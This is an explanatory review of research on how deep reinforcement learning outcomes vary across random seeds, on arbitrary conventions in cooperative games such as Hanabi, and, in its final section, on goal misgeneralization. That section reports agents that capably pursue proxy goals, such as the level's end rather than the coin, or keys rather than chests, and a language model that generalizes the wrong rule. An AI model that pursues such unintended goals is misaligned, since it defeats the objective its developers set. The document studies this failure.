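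For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. Researchers usually summarize this benchmark with the median score across games, but they found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs. They also compared one algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. They needed 25 runs to establish an improvement of 25 per cent and 100 runs for one of 10 per cent. Even when they left the copy's scores unchanged, the two medians could differ by 20 per cent with 100 runs each. They recommend averaging the scores from the middle half of all runs instead, which needs far fewer runs.

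### The shape of the spread

Scores from different runs often don't form a bell curve, so a mean and a standard deviation can describe them poorly. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play its game 100 times. This let them separate the variation between one agent's scores from the variation between agents.

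Clary and colleagues found that scores varied both between games played by the same agent and between agents trained with different seeds. In one setting, all ten agents had similar distributions of scores, so a researcher who ran each for only a few games would have mistaken ordinary variation between games for an effect of the seed. On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when the researchers pooled them across agents. On Q*bert, the scores of single agents trained with the algorithm A2C formed two clusters, and the mean, 2,425, was one of the scores that the agents got least often.

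Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the spread on a larger scale, training PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards varied behaviour, on 59 simulated robot tasks with 100 seeds per task. For about two-thirds of the algorithm-task combinations, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the returns followed a bell curve. On a task where the agent must swing up a pendulum, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include the failures.

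Tanaka and Mahmood measure the spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the range of possible scores. If the 5th percentile run scores 200 out of 1,000 and the 95th scores 900, the spread is 70 per cent. On 48 of the tasks they also tested TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment and plan with it.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Average spread | Average median score | Tasks on which even the 95th percentile run scored under 200 |
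|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 29% | 26 of 48 |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 26% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 40% | 17 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 41% | 19 of 48 |

The spreads are averages over the 21 tasks on which every algorithm learned something, because runs that all fail have similar scores. Each run's score is its average return over the whole of training, so a slow learner scores lower than a fast one with the same final skill. Differences in learning speed don't explain the spread, which was 33 per cent for PPO and 25 per cent for SAC over the last 100,000 steps.

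For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained networks by supervised learning on standard image tasks, and the spread was never more than 5 per cent. This is the most direct evidence so far that scores depend more on chance in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. But accuracy on an image task and return on a robot task are different quantities, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal accuracy can behave differently.

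The evidence for Procgen is less direct. Agarwal and colleagues collected ten runs per game for six algorithms and checked published claims that one improves on another. They calculated the probability that a run of the supposedly better algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game, where 50 per cent means the two are equally likely to win. The probability was only 50 to 70 per cent for several of the published improvements, and 40 to 50 per cent for one.

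A spread between seeds about as large as the gap between algorithms would probably produce such values. They could also arise without any spread between seeds, if one algorithm always won on half of the games and always lost on the other half. The Procgen figures therefore show that a few runs are a weak basis for ranking algorithms, but they don't show how large the seed effect is in any single game.

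### Why some runs never start learning

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, looked for the cause of the spread in returns among simulated robots that learn from images. They used DrQ-v2, a strong agent built on DDPG, on the five tasks where earlier results had varied most. They trained 40 agents per task for 1,000 episodes each.

In the walker task, where a two-legged robot has to walk, the highest possible return is 1,000. The agents averaged 769, with a standard deviation of 350. A few runs caused most of this spread. Several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those had still made none after 1,000. The other runs ended with similar returns.

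Bjorck and colleagues tested four explanations. The first was an unlucky start. They made ten combinations of initial weights and first experience, which the agent gathers by acting at random. From each combination they trained two agents, which drew all their later random numbers separately. If some starts were luckier than others, the two agents would tend to succeed or fail together, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero. Ten pairs per task give only a rough estimate, but the correlation was small on all five tasks.

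The second explanation was that the tasks give an agent no reward to learn from unless it finds a good policy early. In a test of this, replacing a growing share of a trained walker's actions with random ones lowered the return gradually, so a partly correct policy still earns reward.

The third was poor vision. An agent that can't yet interpret its images can't learn to act well, and one that acts badly sees little worth learning from. Bjorck and colleagues gave new agents the image-processing layers of an agent that had already learned. The standard deviation, averaged over the five tasks, hardly changed (174 against 181).

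The fourth was unstable optimization, and here they found a cause. For each joint, the actor computes a number $x$, which can have any size. The function tanh then squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, which the simulated motors accept. To learn, the actor needs to know how a small change in $x$ would change the action, and this is the slope of the function:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\tanh(x) = 1 - \tanh^2(x)$$

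At $x = 1$, the action is 0.76 and the slope is 0.42, while at $x = 5$, the action is 0.9999 and the slope is 0.0002. An actor with large outputs therefore pushes its joints with full force in one direction or the other, and the learning signal that reaches its weights is thousands of times weaker. Bjorck and colleagues found that all the runs seemed to begin in this saturated state. Most escaped, and their returns then rose steadily. In the runs that failed, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training.

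DrQ-v2 adds its exploration noise after the tanh, so a saturated agent still tries varied actions and gathers useful experience, but it can barely learn from that experience. In the drift between equally good options, by contrast, the policy's own choices limit what it experiences.

### Fixes for unstable training

If large outputs cause the failures, keeping the outputs small should prevent them. The most effective single fix was to rescale the vector of values in the last hidden layer of both the actor and the critic to length 1. This cut the average standard deviation from 181 to 92 and raised the average return from 405 to 568. A tiny penalty on large outputs reduced the standard deviation to 100 and raised the return to 468. Limiting the size of each gradient, a common way to stabilize training, didn't help.

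Another fix, spectral normalization, lowered the standard deviation to 105 but also cut the average return to 279. A small spread can mean that all the runs do badly, so the standard deviation is hard to interpret without the average.

Bjorck and colleagues then combined the rescaling, the penalty and an additional exercise for the image layers early in training. With 40 seeds per task, the average returns and standard deviations were:

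| Task | Original agent | Agent with combined fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (walk) | 769 ± 350 | 964 ± 6 |
| Finger (turn, hard) | 279 ± 221 | 654 ± 183 |
| Reacher (hard) | 678 ± 167 | 893 ± 120 |
| Hopper (hop) | 176 ± 90 | 231 ± 41 |
| Acrobot (swing up) | 122 ± 76 | 228 ± 59 |

They also tested the combined agent on 21 tasks, 16 of which they hadn't used to develop it. The average standard deviation fell by more than half, although the return dropped on two tasks. Four of the five tasks with the largest remaining spread had sparse rewards, meaning the agent earns nothing until it comes close to succeeding.

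For these tasks, Bjorck and colleagues made two more changes. They continued the exercise for the image layers throughout training, and they trained DrQ-v2's two critics on the average of their estimates instead of the lower one. Using the lower estimate guards against overestimating rewards but can also undervalue a promising action. With both changes, the standard deviation across the 21 tasks was less than a third of the original agent's.

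### Which random draws matter

Nagarajan and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time in their Breakout experiments. The standard deviation was 12 per cent of the mean score when only the GPU introduced randomness, 7 per cent when only the minibatches varied, 17 per cent for the random exploratory moves, 44 per cent for the initial weights and 38 per cent for randomness in the game itself. The last figure is high partly because the random version of the game was much harder, which lowered the mean score. Agents averaged 29 points there, compared with 109 to 147 in the other groups, and their standard deviation in points was lower than that of the GPU group.

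The 44 per cent for initial weights and the near-zero correlation that Bjorck and colleagues found can both be true of the same agent, though the two studies used different algorithms and tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues changed only the initial weights, to test whether that was enough to change the outcome. Bjorck and colleagues kept the initial weights fixed and changed everything else, to test whether the weights predict the outcome. If small differences grow during training, new initial weights will change the result even though no set of weights is good or bad in itself. Each source of randomness can set off this divergence by itself, so the percentages are not shares of a total.

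With five runs per group, the ranking of the sources is also uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues found a significant difference in spread only between the initial weights and the GPU, and only at a lenient 10 per cent threshold. They found no significant difference between the initial weights and the exploratory moves.

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a robot simulator that always applies an action at the next physics step, which removes the variable delays of the usual software. They used it to train a drone to hover with PPO. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7 per cent of the mean. The environment's seed was the same in all ten runs, so this spread came entirely from the learning algorithm's random draws.

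Without that kind of control, a seed that did well once is at most slightly more likely to do well again. Agarwal and colleagues trained an Atari agent with 100 seeds and then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The correlation between the first and second scores was small, because the GPU operations were not deterministic.

### How much of the spread is avoidable

For DrQ-v2, better optimization removed more than two-thirds of the average standard deviation, but the proportion depended heavily on the task. On the walker, the combined fixes removed 98 per cent, because nearly all of the spread came from runs that never started learning. On the finger task, which has a sparse reward, they removed only 17 per cent. An agent with a sparse reward has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal, and when it first does so depends largely on chance. Some of this spread may be inherent in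 learning by trial and error, although a better way of exploring could reduce it.

The effect of a fix also depends on the algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood tested the same kind of normalization on PPO and SAC with 100 seeds per task. It narrowed the spread or raised the returns for PPO, but for SAC the spread generally stayed the same or grew. They kept each algorithm's default settings, so SAC tuned for normalization might do better. TD-MPC had the smallest spread of the four algorithms, at 12 per cent, still more than twice the largest spread in their supervised experiments.

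If part of the spread comes from agents gathering their own data, the spread should be smaller in offline reinforcement learning, where every agent learns from the same fixed set of recorded experience. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured how much success rates vary across seeds in four offline environments where agents learn to reach specified goals. The average variance was between 0.001 and 0.006, or a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. This is weak support for the idea that feedback between policy and data widens the spread, because the paper averages over many settings, including poor ones in which all the seeds may fail alike. For two of its four algorithms, the more successful settings often varied more.

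The evidence does not support a single figure for how far returns spread across seeds in deep reinforcement learning. Unstable optimization explains most of the spread when a few runs fail outright, and chance differences in exploration probably explain much of it when rewards are rare.

### Returns and goals

Agents can get very different returns without having different goals. A walker stuck with saturated actions gets a low return because it hasn't learned to walk, and nothing suggests it has a different goal. Two HalfCheetah agents with returns of 1,000 and 2,000 may both be running forward, one faster than the other.

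A narrow spread in returns also doesn't imply that the agents learned the same goal. After the fixes, the 40 walkers had almost identical returns, but similar fixes could not determine whether a maze agent pursues the cheese or the corner. More reliable optimization only makes every run reach a high return, which an agent can do in training by pursuing either one.

Agents trained with different seeds can have similar training results but differ in how often they reach their goals in evaluation. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach whichever goal they were given in an 8×8 environment, and training differed only in the seed. Their success rates in evaluation ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent, although their training statistics were similar. One agent succeeded in 46 per cent of training episodes and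 53 per cent of evaluation episodes, while two others succeeded in only 39 per cent of training episodes but in 67 and 65 per cent of evaluation episodes.

Agents with similar returns can also have different skills. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) describes a training method for Craftax, a procedurally generated game in which the agent collects rewards for many separate achievements. Three runs with different seeds had returns of 45.40, 47.50 and 45.33. The first agent never succeeded against the game's warriors, the second did so in 24.58 per cent of its episodes, and the third in 1.82 per cent.

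## Same return, different strategies

Two agents with the same return can play differently, like the maze agents that go up first or right first. This difference doesn't affect the score in a single-player game and is easy to miss, but it can lower the score a lot in a cooperative game, where each player has to understand what the other is doing. Researchers therefore pair agents from separate training runs and measure how many points they lose.

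### Two signals, two meanings

In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), MacQueen and Wright tested a very small signalling game, a version of Tiny Hanabi. Player 1 privately receives hand A or hand B with equal probability, then sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 each choose an action. If both actions match the hand, every player gets 1. Otherwise all get 0.

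Two codes work perfectly, and the rules favour neither. The first signal can mean A and the second B, or the other way round. MacQueen and Wright ran training 30 times from different random starts. Some runs settled on one code and some on the other, and players from runs with different codes failed when they played together. If player 1 uses one code and the others use the opposite one, they pick the wrong action every time.

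The algorithm was counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps a table of how much better each action would have done and needs no neural network. So the split doesn't depend on anything specific to deep learning.

Self-play is training in which an agent plays with copies of itself or with one fixed partner. A convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, such as "the first signal means A".

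The partner makes runs diverge faster than they would alone. Suppose two players each choose left or right and get 1 if they choose the same. Player 1 chooses left with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Left then earns player 1 an average of $q$, and right earns $1-q$. Under the plain policy gradient from the earlier example with two equal options, the expected change in player 1's preference $d$ is

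$$2a\,p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

With $a = 0.5$, this is 0.048 per draw in favour of left when both players are at 0.6, and 0.084 when both are at 0.7. A single agent's preference would only drift, but here a chance lean by one player makes the other lean the same way, which strengthens the first player's lean.

MacQueen and Wright point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy from self-play guarantees at least its value against any opponent. Self-play in such games also keeps training the opponent to exploit weaknesses, whereas two cooperating players have no incentive to try another code once theirs works, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues note in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025).

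### Self-play and cross-play scores

The loss is easy to calculate in a game that Forkel and colleagues use as an illustration. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but Bob doesn't. She can signal "on" or "off" with no penalty, show Bob the animal, which reduces the reward by 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or end the game for a reward of 1.

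Take three invented runs. In runs 1 and 2, "on" means cat, and in run 3 it means dog. Each row of this matrix is the run that Alice comes from, and each column is the run that Bob comes from:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & -10 \\ 10 & 10 & -10 \\ -10 & -10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal holds the scores of players who trained together, and the other entries hold the scores of strangers. For $S$ runs, the self-play score (SP) is the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score (XP) is the mean of everything else:

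$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}$$

Here SP is 10 and XP is $(2 \times 10 - 4 \times 10)/6$, or about −3.3. The gap between them measures how much the players rely on arbitrary conventions. If each run picked either code with equal probability, cross-play would average 0 over many runs. An Alice who always shows the animal would get only 7 in training, but she would also get 7 with any Bob who guesses what he sees.

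### Conventions in Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in order of rank and scores a point for each card, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of hint tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Because hints are scarce, teams give them extra meanings. The hint "blue", for example, may come to mean "play your leftmost card".

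In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues ran an actor-critic algorithm 50 independent times on the two-player game with the same settings. About a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points. Runs with similar final scores could still learn very different conventions. One agent used colour hints to show that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. The ten best agents each scored 20 or more when playing with themselves, but scores dropped sharply when they were paired with one another, and some scored almost nothing with any of the others.

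Rainbow, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, was trained on the same game with the same reward. Unlike the actor-critic's runs, its runs converged on nearly the same strategy, which was mostly to hint a rank to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their Rainbow agent remembered only the last action, which left room for fewer strategies. It also began with so much random play that almost every game failed, so all runs started learning from values close to zero. Rainbow played somewhat worse, with its best two-player agent scoring 20.64 against 22.73 for the actor-critic.

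In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), Yu, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely failure in cross-play follows differences in behaviour. They trained ten seeds of each of three Hanabi algorithms and had all 900 pairings of the 30 agents play 10,000 games each. For each pairing, they calculated how often the new partner chose the action that the agent's training partner would have chosen. The correlation between this similarity and the score was 0.87 to 0.91, so a low cross-play score in these runs was mostly a sign that the two agents acted differently.

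A drop in score doesn't identify the convention behind it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) addresses this limitation by comparing how often played cards fail with the exact probability of failure, calculated using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Agents trained to read hints literally failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted. The gap was about 21.7 points for agents at the fifth level of a training method that allows more interpretation at each level. Five seeds at that level averaged a gap of 21.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, so they relied on conventions to a similar degree, though possibly on different ones.

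Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents' conventional plays during games. Blocking one type lowered the score only slightly, partly because the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several types together lowered it by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77. An agent can evidently do without any one convention as long as it has others, which helps explain how very different sets of conventions can earn the same score.

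### Training with a partner whose labels are shuffled

Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed a way to prevent such conventions in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. In their introductory example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play teams learn to pull one of the nine, but two strangers who each do so have only a one in nine chance of matching. Strangers can match reliably only by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

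Other-Play uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a randomly chosen relabelling of the partner's policy. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 possible orders of the five colours. In every training game, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so a hint that one player gives as "blue" may reach the other as "red". If an agent tries to use "blue" to mean "play your first card", the message usually gets lost.

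Shuffling the labels changes which strategies earn the most. In the cat and dog game, a code earns 10 when the partner's labels match and −10 when they don't, so it now averages 0. Showing the animal still earns 7, which makes it the best choice in every run.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play algorithm for Hanabi, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Some versions also had an extra task, in which the agent learned to predict whether its own cards were playable. The average scores out of 25 were:

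| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20. The seed alone did not cause the whole gap, because most pairs of agents also differed in their networks. Each method had 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. A previously published self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Hu and colleagues had picked that agent for its cross-play score, so its 3-point loss is probably smaller than usual.

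Other-Play removed conventions tied to particular colours. In one mismatched pair of plain SAD agents, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling colours cannot remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner in its group. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks again developed different strategies.

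Other-Play also raised scores with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the published self-play agent.

When Yu and colleagues added Other-Play to their three algorithms, the average cross-play score between seeds fell in every case, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. The standard errors were around 0.9, so the smaller drops could be chance, but none of the three showed the large improvement that Hu and colleagues had found. Randomly replacing a fifth of the partner's moves late in training worked better, and raised the lowest of the three scores from 7.70 to 11.38.

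### Different code and different seeds

Two research teams that implement the same algorithm will write different code as well as use different seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether the code adds to the divergence. They trained agents with Other-Play and PPO in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They used 22 implementations, which differed in details such as network type, weight initialization, learning-rate schedule and discount factor, and trained each with eight seeds, giving 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations that averaged below 5 in self-play, because a pair of weak players fails whatever its conventions are.

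Among the remaining 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of the same implementation (95 per cent interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between different implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation therefore caused no measurable divergence beyond that caused by changing the seed, though the first interval is too wide to rule out a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, and these three affect 36 of the 56 off-diagonal entries in the cross-play matrix. A few weak runs can therefore lower the cross-play average even when all the runs share a convention. Entries that involve the same run are not independent, so Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per implementation when they calculated the uncertainty.

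The study covers one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method. Other-Play is meant to remove arbitrary conventions, so the result may not hold for ordinary self-play, where two implementations might favour different conventions. The same team wrote all 22 versions, so they probably differ less than versions by separate teams would.

### Training settings that make seeds agree

A change to one number can remove most of the gap in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with PPO and varied the coefficient of the entropy bonus, which pulls policies away from early commitment to one code. After training, the agents always took their most likely action. Average scores with four seeds per setting (five for five players) were:

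| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 for five players. With four players, both settings produced teams that scored more than 24 in self-play, but only the high coefficient produced players that could cooperate with partners they had not trained with. Choosing the coefficient by self-play score would have meant picking the low one every time.

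Networks that saw only the latest observation needed a much higher coefficient than networks with a memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to encode its messages in very specialized conventions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Rainbow's runs agreed because a short memory leaves fewer strategies to choose from. Memory may affect the two kinds of algorithm differently, but no one has directly tested either explanation.

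Making the runs agree can also lower their return. In the cat and dog game, when the penalty for showing the animal is 3 points, a bonus coefficient above about 8 leads every run to the best safe strategy. When the penalty is 8 points, that strategy earns only 2. With a bonus strong enough to make the runs agree, Bob still guesses partly at random, so Alice earns more by ending the game for 1 point, and all the runs learn to do that.

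Training on varied levels can have a similar effect. Jha and colleagues built a game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. They expected agents trained by self-play on one fixed layout to settle on conventions such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and these agents did fail with partners from other runs. The researchers then trained agents by self-play on layouts with random starting points and goals, leaving out the original layout. On that layout, the new agents reached 0.931 of the maximum reward with partners they hadn't trained with, close to the 0.955 of a perfectly adapting partner. "Go up" is a useless rule when the squares change position between layouts, so the agents had to learn something that also worked with other partners.

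Some tasks seem to leave agents little room to develop private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five seeds in all 25 combinations. Success rates and realism were nearly the same whether the paired agents came from different seeds or the same one, and this may be because roads and lanes already settle most of what two drivers need to agree on.

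### From cooperative games to single agents

The results from cooperative games apply only partly to single agents. They confirm that agents with equal returns can have different strategies, and that the training recipe affects how much the seed can change the strategy. But they don't indicate how much single agents should differ across seeds, because a partner's choices reinforce a convention, while a maze stays the same whichever route the agent prefers. A single agent's early choices do affect what it sees later, but this reinforces a strategy less strongly than a partner who needs to follow the same convention.

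Two Hanabi agents that misread each other's hints have both learned to score points, and they differ only in the conventions they use to do it. The cross-play results are therefore evidence about strategies, and a seed that changes an agent's conventions need not change its goal.

There is little direct evidence for single agents in procedurally generated levels. The closest case is the Craftax experiment, in which agents with similar returns differed in how often they beat warriors, but it had only three runs and their returns were not quite equal. Yu and colleagues' similarity measure could provide better evidence, because it doesn't really need a partner. A researcher could record one agent playing mazes and count how often an agent trained with another seed would make the same move.

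Policies can behave identically while relying on different features of their input. Gross, Betten and Spieker studied such policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025). They used formal verification, which compares everything the policies can do in the environment instead of a sample of episodes, to confirm that the policies visited the same states and chose the same actions. Groups of these policies acting together coped better with changes to the environment than single policies did. Combining them would have made no difference if they had all responded to the changes in the same way, so some must have responded differently.

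## Proxy goals that recur from run to run

Agents trained with different seeds can adopt incompatible conventions, but several single-agent experiments found the same unintended goal in run after run. These agents earned a high return by pursuing a proxy goal that coincided with the intended objective during training, and they kept pursuing it when the experimenters separated the two. If every seed leads to the same proxy, something in the training setup must favour it. Researchers have changed the levels, how the network receives its input and the order of the training stages, and each change affected the goals that agents learned.

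### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but gets low reward, and appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. An agent that stops doing anything sensible has a capability failure.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows goal misgeneralization and a capability failure in the same agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, and in training it could follow an expert bot that took the correct order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and was penalized repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards. This was goal misgeneralization, and the agent did worse than one that did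 nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. In the first, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward. In the second, it is a device, meaning a fixed rule that reacts to its observations without a goal. Let $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the path averaged over many possible rewards, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over many possible fixed rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

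They checked this definition on a 20×20 grid with paths they constructed by rule. For paths that led to the goal's former location, $-\ln p$ was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which favours the agent explanation by a factor of millions. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the device explanation. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the Procgen games they proposed a plausible goal after watching the agents play. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that they never formally define how low a reward must be to count as low.

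Shah and colleagues use a wider definition that covers any learning system. It requires that the trained system can achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at least after a little further tuning, but that its behaviour fits some other goal. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

The wider definition includes cases without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. Given $6 + 2$, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question", and the model generalized to the second rule, which fails when nothing is missing.

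Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn general skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions. Whether agents learn the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to learn it when it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the reward. Shah and colleagues add that random effects, such as the initial weights, also affect the outcome. Repeating an experiment with new seeds can show how much these random effects matter.

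### The coin at the end of the level

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

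Langosco and colleagues report that each unintended goal they describe was consistent across multiple training seeds, but they don't state how many. The agreement is weaker evidence if there were only a few. If three runs out of three produce an agent that goes to the end of the level, up to 63 per cent of seeds could still produce one that pursues the coin, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With ten runs out of ten, that limit falls to 26 per cent.

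Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds, using V-MPO instead of PPO, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels. Their agents also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. Over 1,000 test episodes per seed, the average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so the agents collected coins only when they happened to run into them. If even one or two of the ten had reliably gone for the coin, the average with visible coins should have been noticeably higher.

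The two recipes used the same game and coin position but different algorithms, networks and numbers of levels, so the proxy doesn't seem to be specific to PPO. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the first study, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) suggest that agents learn to go to the end of the level because moving as far right as possible is a very simple rule for choosing actions.

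The two studies differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them even though their main goal was to reach the end.

### Corners, colours and keys

The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues similarly went to the usual corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In both games, the proxy goal is to reach a position rather than the intended object.

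Their next experiment removed position as a cue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, leaving out those where the red line was in the way. jbkjr and Langosco describe an earlier version in which an agent trained to reach a yellow gem was tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, again following colour over shape.

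A count of 102 test cases measures how reliably a trained agent makes the same choice, but not whether an agent trained with another seed would make it too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later tested the effect of the seed by retraining agents for the gem and line experiment with hundreds of seeds.

In the third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

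Collecting keys is an imperfect proxy even in training, because the agent gets no reward for a key until it opens a chest with it. But when keys are scarce, an agent that collects every key it sees loses very little reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn this proxy partly because keys give more frequent feedback than chests.

### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

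All these agents trained with PPO. Langosco and colleagues tested whether PPO's actor and critic had learned the same goal in CoinRun. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. It predicted a much higher return at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on its predictions.

They then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic predicted the highest return just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had learned to maximize the critic's prediction, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

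The two goals never conflicted in training, because an episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin. The critic had to predict returns, and being near the wall helps predict them. The actor only had to choose actions, and moving right was almost always correct. A difference like this could cause a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the intended one.

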